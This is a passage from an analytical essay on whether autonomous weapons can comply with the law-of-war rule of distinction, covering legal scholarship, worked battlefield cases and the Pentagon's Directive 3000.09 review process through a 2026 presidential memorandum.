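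The United States used to reject any such presumption. The 2015 Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained one, according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). According to another article in the same series, the Pentagon reasoned that fighters might exploit a presumption by hiding among civilians, which would put the civilians in more danger.

In July 2023 the Pentagon changed its position. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. But the presumption is a starting point for a good-faith judgment, so a commander may still attack despite some doubt. One contributor to the Lieber Institute series complained that even this was stricter than the law required. The gap between the US rule and the Protocol's may be modest in practice. Britain, which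 did ratify the Protocol, declared that it would apply the presumption about people only where substantial doubt remained.

Soldiers apply these rules without quantifying their doubt, but a programmer has to set a numerical threshold for the weapon. In *Out of the loop* (2013), Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, both lawyers with US military backgrounds, are not troubled by this. They treat autonomous weapons as a matter of compliance with existing rules, and they think designers could build in a threshold for doubt and raise it where civilians are likely to be present.

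A threshold can only address doubt about what the sensor has detected. If a camera has a perfect view of a man with a rifle, the recogniser may be 99 per cent sure of the rifle, but the commander would still not know whether the man is a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding his goats.

### Five kinds of target

How hard distinction is depends heavily on the target:

| Target | What makes an attack lawful | What a machine would have to work out |
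|---|---|---|
| Object that is military by nature, such as a tank | Its type, and some advantage in destroying it | What type of object it is, and whether it is still in use |
| Object that is military only by use, such as a house with snipers inside | What people are using it for now | Who is inside, what they are doing and whether they have left |
| Uniformed combatant | Membership of the enemy's forces | Whose uniform it is, and whether the wearer is a medic or chaplain |
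| Civilian taking a direct part in hostilities | The person's conduct, while it lasts | What the person is doing, for which side, and whether it is over |
| Person who is surrendering or disabled by wounds | Nothing, unless the person resumes fighting or tries to escape | What a gesture means, or whether an injured person can still fight |

#### Objects

The first row is the easiest for software. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2025), the fullest recent defence of autonomous weapons under this rule, describes attacks on tanks, jets and bunkers as largely an exercise in object recognition. Wood accepts that an anti-tank weapon might attack heavy construction vehicles by mistake, and thinks a commander has to allow for this when choosing where to use it. Recognising a tank is also not always enough, since destroying one that is burnt out or in a museum offers no military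 advantage.

A building that is military only by use may look the same whether it holds troops, stands empty or houses a school. To tell the difference, a machine would need to watch it for long enough to see who comes and goes, or have access to other intelligence such as intercepted calls. The site at Minab had changed from a naval compound to a school, and the database did not reflect the change. Location and purpose are even harder for a machine to assess. A bridge may become a military objective because an enemy column will need to cross it that night, and a picture of the bridge would not reveal that plan.

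#### Combatants and civilians who fight

Wood argues that machines can already match clothing to a uniform, and that a weapon need only do this about as well as a soldier in the same position. But uniforms are a less reliable guide than this suggests. In Ukraine, both armies have used similar clothing and equipment and have marked their troops with coloured tape. Medics and chaplains also wear uniforms, but nobody may attack them while they keep to their medical or religious duties, so the weapon would have to detect a red cross on an armband.

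Civilians who take part in the fighting are a much bigger problem, because their protection depends on what they do. The ICRC's 2009 guidance sets three tests for whether an act counts as taking part. The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects. It must cause that harm directly, and the person must be acting in support of one side against another. The ICRC acknowledges that this guidance is not legally binding, and the United States does not accept all of it. For example, the Law of War Manual allows attacks on members of an organised armed group even when they are not fighting. But analysts usually infer membership from months of intelligence, so the wider US rule does not make it any easier for a munition to identify a lawful target.

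Some acts that can meet the three tests look like ordinary civilian activity. Wood lists keeping watch, calling in mortar fire on a mobile phone, carrying supplies to fighters and laying homemade bombs. He argues that a weapon should treat everyone as a civilian until they do something unmistakable, such as aiming a gun at friendly troops. This would spare many civilians if the software can tell aiming a gun from carrying one. It would also spare lookouts and people calling in mortar fire, which limits how useful the weapon is against an insurgency.

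#### Surrender and wounds

Article 41 of the Protocol prohibits attacks on anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender" or whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves. The prohibition applies if the attacker recognises the person's condition, or should recognise it in the circumstances.

Critics say a machine cannot read intentions. Wood replies that it does not have to, because the law puts the burden on the person surrendering to make that intention clear, by dropping their weapons and raising both hands or by waving a white flag. Software can look for such signs. The makers of the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun, reportedly designed it to recognise raised arms.

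He is right about the wording of the law, but people do not always surrender in the standard way. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut, under attack from Ukrainian drones, made pleading gestures at a drone's camera. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Ukrainians watching him decided to spare him and dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, which he did. An unsupervised drone with a list of approved gestures might not have recognized that he was surrendering. It would also have had no way to accept his surrender except by flying away.

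Wounds are harder to assess than raised hands, since an injured soldier who keeps shooting remains a lawful target. How much an attacker must notice depends on what they can reasonably find out. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after a German general whom a US tribunal judged in 1948 on the information he had at the time. Wood uses it to explain why an infantryman clearing a trench has to recognise a helpless enemy whom a pilot flying overhead would miss. A small drone hovering three metres from a wounded man has a better view than a pilot, so by the same reasoning a force that uses one may have to meet a standard closer to the infantryman's.

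### What proportionality and precautions add

After someone has identified a lawful target, software can do only half of the proportionality assessment. It can estimate civilian harm by counting people inside a blast radius, but it cannot assess the military advantage, which depends on the commander's plan and may change during the flight, for instance if the enemy abandons the position the target was supporting.

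The duty to take precautions also covers the choice of weapon and the time of attack, which people can settle before launch. But if the weapon has no link to an operator, only the weapon can call off the attack after launch, as with the bus in the launcher example.

### The arguments against

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, argued in 2012 that robots could not comply with the rule, for three reasons. Their sensors and vision software could not reliably separate civilians from combatants. Nobody had a definition of "civilian" precise enough to turn into a program. Even with better sensors, robots would lack the common sense and situational awareness that people use to interpret what they see.

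The first of these reasons has weakened most over time. CNAS's *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018) warned that the pace of change is a major problem for any ban designed around the technology available at the time. Modern neural networks have also weakened the second reason slightly, because they learn from examples and do not need a written definition. But somebody has to label the examples, and a photograph of an armed man in jeans does not contain enough information to label him correctly. Engineers could add context, such as where he came from and whom he called, but in many places they would not have it.

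Human Rights Watch made a similar argument in *Losing Humanity*, using an example that other critics have often repeated. A mother runs towards soldiers, shouting at her two children, who are playing nearby with toy guns. A soldier could recognise her fear and see that the children are playing, while a machine might detect two armed people and a third charging. The example is persuasive about a machine that attacks anything armed or fast, but less persuasive about one that holds fire until somebody shoots. Soldiers have also killed children with toy guns.

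Peter Asaro, a philosopher at The New School in New York, argued in 2012 that the law of war assumes a human being will consider the particular case before killing, much as a fair trial requires a judge and not merely a correct verdict. In his view, delegating that decision would be wrong even if the machine made fewer mistakes. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has objected that arguments of this kind treat a machine as if it decided the way a person does. Schwarz and Renic (2025) reply in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that the argument does not depend on this assumption. Their concern is that a machine takes over a role that people had always understood to rest on human judgment.

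This argument does not depend on how well software recognizes targets. As an account of existing law, though, it is hard to reconcile with weapons such as the CAPTOR mine, which the Navy operated for years without a person judging each submarine. It is stronger as a case for a new rule. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which most states but not the United States have joined, is a partial precedent. Its members gave up mines that a footstep can set off, whether a soldier's or a civilian's, but kept the right to use mines designed to be set off by vehicles.

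The ICRC takes a similar position. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can adequately predict or explain. It would permit others only against objects that are military by nature, and within limits on, for instance, how long and how widely they operate. The table above gives this position some support, since nearly all the inferences a machine cannot make from appearance concern people or buildings people are using.

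### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, took the opposite view and tried to show how a machine might comply. With funding from the US Army, he designed software called an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the part that fires. In simplified form it works like this:

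1. Authorisation: a person permits lethal force for the mission and accepts responsibility for it.
2. Evidence: the software turns sensor readings and map data into statements, such as "enemy vehicle" or "inside a cemetery". If it cannot identify the target well enough, it does not fire.
3. Prohibitions: it checks these statements against rules taken from the law of war. Breaking any one of them blocks the attack.
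4. Obligations: it checks whether the rules of engagement for the mission call for an attack on this target. If they do not, it holds fire, even if nothing prohibits the attack.
5. Proportionality: it compares weapons, aiming points and firing positions to find the option that would harm civilians least while still destroying the target. If the harm would be too great in every case, it refuses.
6. Permission: only if the attack passes every check does the governor let the weapon fire.

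The default is therefore not to shoot. An operator could override a refusal, but would have to take responsibility for doing so.

Arkin's team tested the governor in simulation. In one scenario, modelled on an incident in Afghanistan in 2006, a drone found a large group of Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because its rules protected cemeteries. US commanders had also decided not to attack in the real case. But Arkin's team had already given the software the men's identity and the cemetery's location. The test showed that a program can apply rules to facts it has been given, but not that a drone could establish those facts reliably enough, which is most of the distinction problem.

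Arkin knew that recognition was unsolved. He claimed that robots might eventually behave better than soldiers, not perfectly. A robot does not panic or want revenge, and it can wait for the enemy to shoot first because nobody dies if it is destroyed. He cited a US Army mental health survey from Iraq, published in 2006, in which about a tenth of soldiers and Marines admitted mistreating civilians, and fewer than half agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. Fatigue would be another reason to expect robots to do better, since *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes it as a cause of slower reactions and bad decisions among drone crews.

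These are good reasons to expect fewer atrocities, but a soldier who mistreats a prisoner usually knows who the prisoner is. Removing anger and fatigue would not help a robot identify the man in jeans. Holding fire until it is shot at would help, provided its commander is willing to lose robots. This may be the most valuable part of Arkin's case, since a soldier cannot reasonably be asked to do the same.

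### Conditions set by Schmitt and Sassòli

The legal defence of autonomous weapons starts from the difference between a weapon that is unlawful in itself and one that somebody uses unlawfully. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL*, quotes the Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein's remark that indiscriminate use in one battle "does not stain the weapons themselves". A rifle, for example, is lawful even though a soldier can fire it into a crowd. In Schmitt's view, even a weapon that cannot recognise civilians can be lawful where there are none, such as in remote desert or on the open ocean.

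Schmitt's conditions concern how commanders use the weapon. They must know what it can and cannot do, keep it away from places where it cannot comply with the law, and choose another available weapon if that would achieve the same result with less harm to civilians. These conditions are hard to meet in a crowded area, and Schmitt does not claim that current machines could meet them everywhere.

Marco Sassòli, a law professor in Geneva, argued along similar lines in 2014 but set stricter requirements for the machine. It would have to sense the information that the rule depends on and comply with the law at least as well as a person would. It would also need constant updates about military operations to judge proportionality. The people who program and launch it would have to understand it well enough to foresee what it will do. A munition searching for targets on its own while its communications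 are jammed could not receive those updates, so in most cases Sassòli's conditions would confine it to targets with no civilians nearby.

### Canning: machines target machines

John Canning, an engineer at a US Navy weapons laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, proposed a simpler division in 2006. Machines could target other machines on their own, but people would make any decision to target a person. An armed robot could destroy a radar, a missile launcher or a tank without an operator's approval, but would need that approval before attacking a soldier. The operator could also switch the robot between the two modes during a mission.

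Limiting fully automated weapons to targeting equipment, not people, would remove the cases that machines handle worst. A robot built to attack tanks would not target the crew climbing out of one, so it would not have to judge whether they were surrendering. The limit also fits much of what US forces have already built, including Phalanx, CAPTOR and LOCAAS.

Even if robots target only machines, tanks and launchers usually have people in them, so the robot would kill people anyway, though lawfully if the vehicle is a military objective. Canning, a Navy weapons engineer, also counted small arms as machines. He later imagined a robot that would disarm a fighter by destroying the rifle in his hands, but almost any weapon that could do this at a distance would kill the fighter too. The proposal is much more convincing if it covers vehicles and heavy equipment and leaves out anything a person can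 carry. It then comes close to the ICRC's line between people and objects.

### Three claims that people confuse

Much of the argument between these writers comes from treating three different claims as one.

The law does not require a machine to judge distinction itself, although Sharkey and Human Rights Watch reason as if it did, and Arkin tries to meet that requirement. A bomb cannot distinguish anything, and nobody thinks this makes bombs unlawful. A machine needs some judgment of its own only if its user has not already distinguished military targets from civilians and civilian objects.

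Schmitt and the Law of War Manual hold that a commander can satisfy the rule by limiting the place, time and type of target. That is correct only where the limits exclude civilians. Wood argues that an autonomous weapon merely "executes processes" that a commander has started and is not itself an actor. If so, the commander has to be able to say which military objective each attack was directed at. "Any launcher in this valley" is arguably an answer, but "any suspicious person in this district" is not, because nobody has decided that those people are lawful targets and, on this view, the machine cannot decide it.

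Matching human performance would not be enough for a machine to satisfy the rule, because the Protocol sets no permitted error rate and requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify targets. Human performance is still useful evidence of what is reasonable, though it is not always high. Larry Lewis, an analyst who has studied civilian casualties for the US military, attributed about half of those that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In its report to Congress for 2025, the Pentagon acknowledged that three US airstrikes in Yemen had killed more than 150 civilians, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026). Eighty of them died at Ras Issa, a port that handled humanitarian aid, and 68 at a detention centre for migrants.

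The Yemen figures also show a flaw in the comparison, because machines that matched people at recognising objects would not necessarily match them at the rest of the task. A port is easy to recognise, so perfect object recognition would have made no difference at Ras Issa. The questions there are whether the port was a lawful target and whether the harm was excessive. At the detention centre, attackers needed to know who was inside.

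#### A bomb or a drone

A hypothetical case from Wood tests all three claims. Five to ten civilians work among the soldiers in an enemy command centre in a city. Destroying the centre is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a precision-guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or send in an armed autonomous drone that recognises uniforms and weapons. The drone sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so the attacker expects it to shoot three to five civilians.

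Many people feel that the drone is worse because it would pick out a cleaner and shoot her, while the bomb would kill her incidentally. Wood replies that in both cases the commander is attacking the command centre and knows that civilians will die. Since the drone would kill fewer of them, the duty to minimise harm would require the commander to use it.

The argument is strong for this building, but it depends on a person having already chosen a specific military objective and on the drone staying inside it. If the same drone searched a whole neighbourhood, its mistakes could not count as incidental to an attack on such an objective. The example also leaves out surrender. Soldiers have no time to surrender to a bomb, but some would put their hands up when a drone started shooting in the next room. Because the drone can choose among people more precisely than a bomb can, more of the rule applies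 to it, and it would break the rule by shooting soldiers whose surrender it was in a position to detect.

### A case that passes: warships in a cleared sea area

Suppose a fleet wants to attack enemy destroyers beyond the range of its radio links. It plans to launch munitions that search a defined area of open sea and attack any ship matching a destroyer in their target library.

A destroyer is a military objective by nature, so nobody has to infer how its crew is using it. The staff check satellite images, ships' transponder signals and reports from patrol aircraft, and find no merchant, fishing, neutral or hospital ships in the box. The nearest is a cargo ship 80 km from the edge that can travel at 40 km/h. The survey is half an hour old at launch and the munitions take another half hour to arrive. The staff can then work out how long the box will stay clear:

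**Safe search time = distance to nearest civilian ship ÷ its speed − age of survey − flight time**

That gives 80 ÷ 40 − 0.5 − 0.5, or one hour, and a careful commander would set a shorter time. If the nearest ship were a ferry capable of 70 km/h, the safe time would fall to about nine minutes.

Even a poor recogniser would endanger no civilians within the hour, because there are none it could confuse with a destroyer. The commander has verified the target type and the area, expects no civilian harm to weigh against the military advantage, and has chosen a time limit that removes most of the need to call the attack off. The Additional Protocol also has less detailed rules for battles between ships. It requires states that are party to it to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses, and leaves most of the subject to the law of naval warfare.

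Some duties remain. A ship can surrender by lowering its flag, which a munition may not detect, although a crew firing an ordinary missile over the horizon would not see it either. After a hit, survivors in the water are protected, so the commander should limit how many munitions can attack the same ship. The area must also actually be clear of civilian vessels. The commander cannot simply announce a danger zone and treat whatever stays inside it as hostile, because a fishing boat does not become a military objective by ignoring a warning. With those limits, full automation can satisfy the rule here, and the commander does nearly all of the distinguishing.

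### A case that fails: armed men in a town

Suppose militia fighters in ordinary clothes hold part of a town, and a commander wants to release drones to attack armed men there. Of the 40 people carrying rifles in the area, 12 belong to the militia and the other 28 are policemen, shop guards and householders afraid of looters.

Even if the drones recognise rifles perfectly, they can attack 28 people who are not lawful targets, or 70 per cent of those they select. Better cameras or a higher threshold would not change that figure, since the software already identifies every rifle correctly. The drones would also miss the militia's unarmed lookouts.

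Limits on place and time do not make the plan satisfy the distinction rule, because the civilians live there. A night-time curfew might reduce their number, but a householder with a rifle at two in the morning is, if anything, more likely to be guarding his home. The commander has no information indicating that any particular armed man is a fighter, so both the Protocol's rule on doubt and the Pentagon's presumption would protect all 40.

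The commander could narrow the instruction to people who are firing at friendly troops. Wood would defend this version, which is much better. The drones would then need to determine who fired, at whom, and whether the person has since dropped the gun, all within a few seconds and among echoes and people running for cover. The case would deserve another look if testers showed that a drone could do this about as reliably as a soldier, but no public test has come close to showing that. The instruction would also apply only where friendly troops are close enough to be fired at, and in those places someone can often approve the target.

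Soldiers also find it very hard to tell fighters from civilians in such towns. But a soldier who is unsure can wait, shout a warning, ask a neighbour or move to get a better view, and an officer can arrest a man instead of shooting him. A drone that can only attack or fly on has fewer ways to resolve doubt.

### Military arguments in 2026

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, makes nearly the same division, based on his own experience. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khost, in eastern Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour battle. Intercepted radio calls indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers saw movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong position. They wounded two fellow Rangers, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

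Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean. He rejects them for close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He thinks more data will not solve this problem, because computers calculate probabilities rather than make judgments.

His own story is awkward evidence for that conclusion. He was an experienced officer using exactly the judgment he wants to preserve, and he was wrong. A machine with the same three reports would probably have fired too, so the incident does not favour either side much. It does support him on responsibility. He told his commander at once that the decision had been his, whereas after a mistake by an unsupervised weapon several people could each point to someone else. (The people hit were soldiers on his own side, so this was a failure to identify a target but not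 a breach of the rule protecting civilians.)

David Deptula, the retired Air Force general, makes the opposite case in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*. He expects well-designed weapons in the hands of experienced operators to comply with the law and improve on current practice. Deveraux, who places human control in the decisions before launch, thinks a certified staff's planning provides enough judgment and warns against reserving the launch decision for needlessly senior officers. Both arguments suit the sea case well, but in the town even the most thorough staff would lack the information needed to tell the 12 fighters from the other 28 men.

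Michael Carey's map proposal, from the Lieber Institute article, comes closer to addressing this. Commanders would assess the risk in each cell of the map and cap the autonomy of weapons there. In an empty cell, a certified weapon could attack a defined type of target by itself. In a cell with a hospital, only a weapon with a higher rating could do so; otherwise, a person would have to decide. Each cell would carry its approver's name and an expiry time, so investigators could ask whether that person had classified it properly.

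Under this scheme the town would presumably be high-risk, and Carey and Ramos would want the same thing there. They differ more over intermediate areas, such as farmland that looked empty earlier in the day. Carey concedes that keeping the map accurate as a battle moves is "the real work". He also expects AI to become better than people at rating the cells, and would let it draft the map for officers to approve. That would bring back the problem of hurried approval, but for a whole area at once instead of a single target.

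Ramos thinks the outcome might have been different if software had compared his reports that day and flagged a contradiction between them. As such checks become available, the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target may come to require them, including when a person makes the decision to attack.

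## How the Pentagon approves autonomous weapons

The Pentagon must develop and field a suitable munition before a commander can send it to search a cleared area of sea. Directive 3000.09 governs both development and fielding, and it does not ban any type of weapon. Most weapons go through the ordinary purchasing process, but some also need the approval of three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding.

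### Which weapons need senior review

Under the Department of Defense's 2023 text, an autonomous weapon system needs senior review unless its intended use fits an exemption. The exemptions cover:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended for autonomous use
- supervised weapons that defend a base with people on it, or a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle, against attacks that are very fast or too numerous to handle one by one
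- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming a radar

The defensive exemptions apply only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. Phalanx qualifies when it fires at a missile, but a sentry gun that selects people as targets does not, even with an operator supervising it.

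A weapon exempt from senior review still needs realistic testing and a legal review, and the Pentagon's purchasing rules are supposed to require its sponsors to record why it is exempt. The directive does not cover mines, so a modern version of the CAPTOR mine would not need senior review.

Approval covers a particular weapon for particular uses. The weapon's sponsors have to apply again if they substantially change its algorithms, missions, operating environment or targets, or expect substantially different enemy countermeasures. The directive does not define what counts as substantial.

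It is also unclear who makes the final decision on whether a weapon needs review. A working group of policy, legal, testing and military staff can advise a service on this, but only when the service asks. Human Rights Watch called on the Pentagon to clarify who is responsible.

### Who signs, and when

For a weapon that the Pentagon develops itself, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Early work: engineers can explore the technology without senior review. Formal development starts later, usually after a review of the preliminary design.
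2. Application: the service sends its request to the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office.
3. First approval: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree before formal development.
4. Development: the service builds the weapon, tests it and trains its operators.
5. Second approval: the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman decide again before fielding, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.
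6. Monitoring: the service watches for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more testing or another review.

Any one of the three can block a weapon at either stage. Fielding a weapon means making it available for operational use, however it was bought. A service can try a prototype in an exercise without the second approval, but needs that approval to send it to a war.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Any of the four officials who sign approvals can request a waiver. The directive does not define "urgent", set an expiry date for waivers or require the Pentagon to announce them.

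### What the reviewers check

The first review looks mainly at designs and plans, and the second at whether they worked:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations of the weapon, training and procedures have confirmed this |
| Time and area | The weapon will keep to the limits its commander intends, or else stop or ask an operator | Testing gives enough confidence that it does |
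| People and objects that are not targets | The design and planned use take account of the risk to them | Commanders and operators can use the weapon with care and within the law of war |
| Failure and tampering | The design reduces the chance of both and the damage they could do | Safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring for new problems |
| Testing | Plans cover realistic conditions and enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed the weapon in those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
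| Controls | The design includes suitable controls | Trained operators can understand them, see the weapon's status and switch functions on and off |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

If the weapon uses AI, the reviewers also check it against the Pentagon's ethical principles. One of these requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

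None of this requires an operator to be able to stop every attack. A munition could meet the time limit by carrying a timer. It is less clear whether a timer also satisfies the ethical principle, since the munition could go wrong well before its time runs out.

The directive also sets no maximum error rate or other figure for reliability, though the under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum reliability standards. The reviewers have to reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", which, according to the glossary, does not mean removing all risk by never attacking. They could demand the roughly 3,000 error-free trials needed to support a claim of one mistake in 1,000, or accept far fewer.

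### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" allows

The directive does not require a human in the loop, and the phrase "in the loop" does not appear in it. Many people believe it does require one, and Pentagon officials have encouraged the mistake. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected the same mistake about the 2012 text. Later, in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said the department maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop". The official may have meant that a person always decides to activate the weapon, which is a much weaker assurance.

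The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the right level depends on the situation.

People may exercise this judgment before launch. In the first review, the reviewers check whether a design allows for it in the "planning and employment processes", so they could decide that choosing the type of target, the search area and the time limit is enough. They could approve the ship-hunting munitions in the previous section on this basis, although no person would see the destroyers before the attack. But they could decide that a drone that hunts armed men in a town needs a person to approve each target.

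The same standard applies to semi-autonomous weapons, and an officer's hurried approval may not meet it. The directive's rules on training and displays address part of this problem. But software that only recommends targets is not a weapon system, so Maven's recommendation of the school at Minab would not have triggered a senior review.

### Four weapons under the rules

These hypothetical weapons show where the line falls:

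| Weapon | How it attacks | Is senior review required? |
|---|---|---|
| Marked-target drone | An operator marks a truck on the screen, and the drone attacks that truck even if jamming cuts the link | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| Base-defence gun | It fires by itself at incoming drones while an operator watches | No, because it is a supervised defence against equipment |
| Launcher hunter | It searches a road and attacks any missile launcher unless an operator stops it | Yes, before development and before fielding |
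| Marked-target drone with new software | It works like the first drone, but picks a launcher itself if jamming cuts the link before an operator has marked one | Yes, because the new mode is autonomous |

A gun that defends a base under human supervision is exempt from review, but a supervised drone that hunts for launchers is not, because it goes looking for targets to attack. The gun would need review too if the base set it to fire at people climbing the fence. The drone's reviewers would have to ask what happens if a bus stops beside the target while the operator is busy with another drone.

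The fourth weapon may be the most important because its hardware is identical to the first drone's. The directive addresses the danger that a software update could make a weapon fully automated. Even under heavy jamming, combatant commanders may not let their forces modify a weapon in this way without the senior approvals, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver.

The result also depends on what the sponsors say they intend. If every marked-target drone came with the new software but the service said it would never use that mode, the service might argue that the drone was still exempt. The directive contains little to help reviewers test such a promise.

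### What changed between 2012 and 2023

When the Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, it announced that the core was unchanged, as ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reported. That is broadly right, although several details changed:

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Military reviewer | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Vice chairman |
| Exempt supervised defence | Crewed bases and platforms | Also deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and defence by weapons located elsewhere on a network |
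| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms that lose their link | Must not select new targets | No separate rule |
| AI | No specific requirements | Ethical principles, and tests of how quickly engineers can reprogram the weapon |
| What testing should achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as expected | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
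| Waiver | Could not cover the legal review | No such exception |

Dropping the 2012 rule on lost links probably has little practical effect, though it looks like a major loosening. A drone designed to choose new targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior review under either version. The 2012 wording was harder to evade, however, because it applied to the drone's design, not its sponsors' intended use.

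The waiver changed in a similar way. The 2012 version from the Department of Defense let the deputy secretary waive the other requirements but not the legal review. The 2023 version dropped that exception, but a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the services to conduct legal reviews. A waiver could therefore free senior officials from having to confirm that a legal review has taken place, but the service would still have to conduct one.

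The Arms Control Association thought the revision could be read as making the requirements stricter through its ethical principles, or as showing developers how to get weapons approved through its clearer procedure. Both readings seem right, because a flow chart helps developers prepare for the review and makes them less likely to skip it by accident.

### How often the Pentagon has used the review

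Very little is public about these approvals. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense (2023) wrote that this could be because no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review, or because any that did had received a waiver.

Officials have since said less about these reviews. Human Rights Watch reports that in January 2023 a Pentagon official would not comment "on individual weapons systems" when asked whether any had gone through the 2012 process. That October, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had undergone, were undergoing or would undergo review.

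The Pentagon appears never to have publicly named a weapon that it approved or rejected under the directive, but it may have fielded one since 2019. The low number before then is less surprising given that the Air Force dropped LOCAAS before the directive existed, the supervised defences in service were exempt, and operators chose the targets for most of the newer drones. Some developers may also have kept a person in the loop partly to avoid the review, though there would be little public record of such decisions.

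Congress may know more than the public. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The fiscal 2025 act requires it to report to them periodically on approvals and waivers until the end of 2029.

### Memorandum 11 and Senator Gallego's questions

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which covers AI across the military and intelligence agencies. The White House set a deadline of 3 September, 90 days later, for updating the directive. Yearly reviews are to follow, and according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, they put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

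The memorandum does not specify any changes to the senior review, the exemptions or the waiver. The update has to fit the memorandum's general policy, which could support quite different revisions. The memorandum directs agencies to speed up AI adoption by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, controllable and rigorously tested. Commanders remain accountable for following the Constitution and the laws that protect civil liberties.

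The definition of "controllability" could matter for full automation, because it requires the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action as needed. A crew cannot monitor or correct a munition during flight if it is searching without a link, so the munition would fail a strict reading of the definition. It might meet a looser reading, since the crew could examine the results afterwards and correct the software before the next launch. The memorandum criticises other countries for neglecting "appropriate human oversight" but does not define what oversight the United States should require.

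Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum and asked for answers by 26 June. He worried that a rushed update could weaken testing and human judgment. In summary, his questions were:

1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or targeting software?
2. Has the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries might exploit accidents to undermine US access to bases and airspace in allied countries?
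3. How is it balancing speed against the risk that an enemy will manipulate a weapon into hitting friendly troops or civilians?
4. What protects civilians in countries that host US forces?
5. Has it briefed allies about autonomous weapons based in their territory or passing through it, and how often does it do so?
6. Which civilian-harm staff are working on these risks, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group have its own?

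The second and third questions add a military argument for careful review. A host country might close an airfield to US forces after a single accident, and losing the airfield could hurt them more than the weapon had helped. An enemy would then have a reason to cause such an accident, for example with decoys or adversarial patterns. The first and last questions also cover decision-support software, which the 2023 directive does not cover. Gallego told NOTUS the following week that he had not yet heard back from Hegseth's office.

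#### Has the Pentagon issued the update?

News and web searches on 4 December 2026, three months after the deadline, found no updated directive and no report that the Pentagon had issued one. The January 2023 version was therefore still the latest public text. The update may be late, or the Pentagon may have issued it without publicity, as it did with the targeting doctrine in April. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive issues, so even a published directive might not contain all the rules.

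Without a text, it is impossible to say whether the senior review has become faster, narrower or stricter. CSIS wants the revised policy to treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system, because the software that connects sensors to weapons can matter more than any one drone. This could bring some software like Maven under the directive. The policy would also need a clear limit on which software counts, or senior officials might have to review every program that sorts intelligence.

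ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo on counter-drone weapons that Hegseth signed on 28 September, which gives some indication of his priorities. The memo calls for legal reviews of these weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information and bars services from repeating a safety review unless a change creates new risk. It tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and requires officials who reject a request to explain why in writing. The memo does not change Directive 3000.09, and many supervised counter-drone weapons would be exempt from the senior review anyway.

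### Too slow or too weak?

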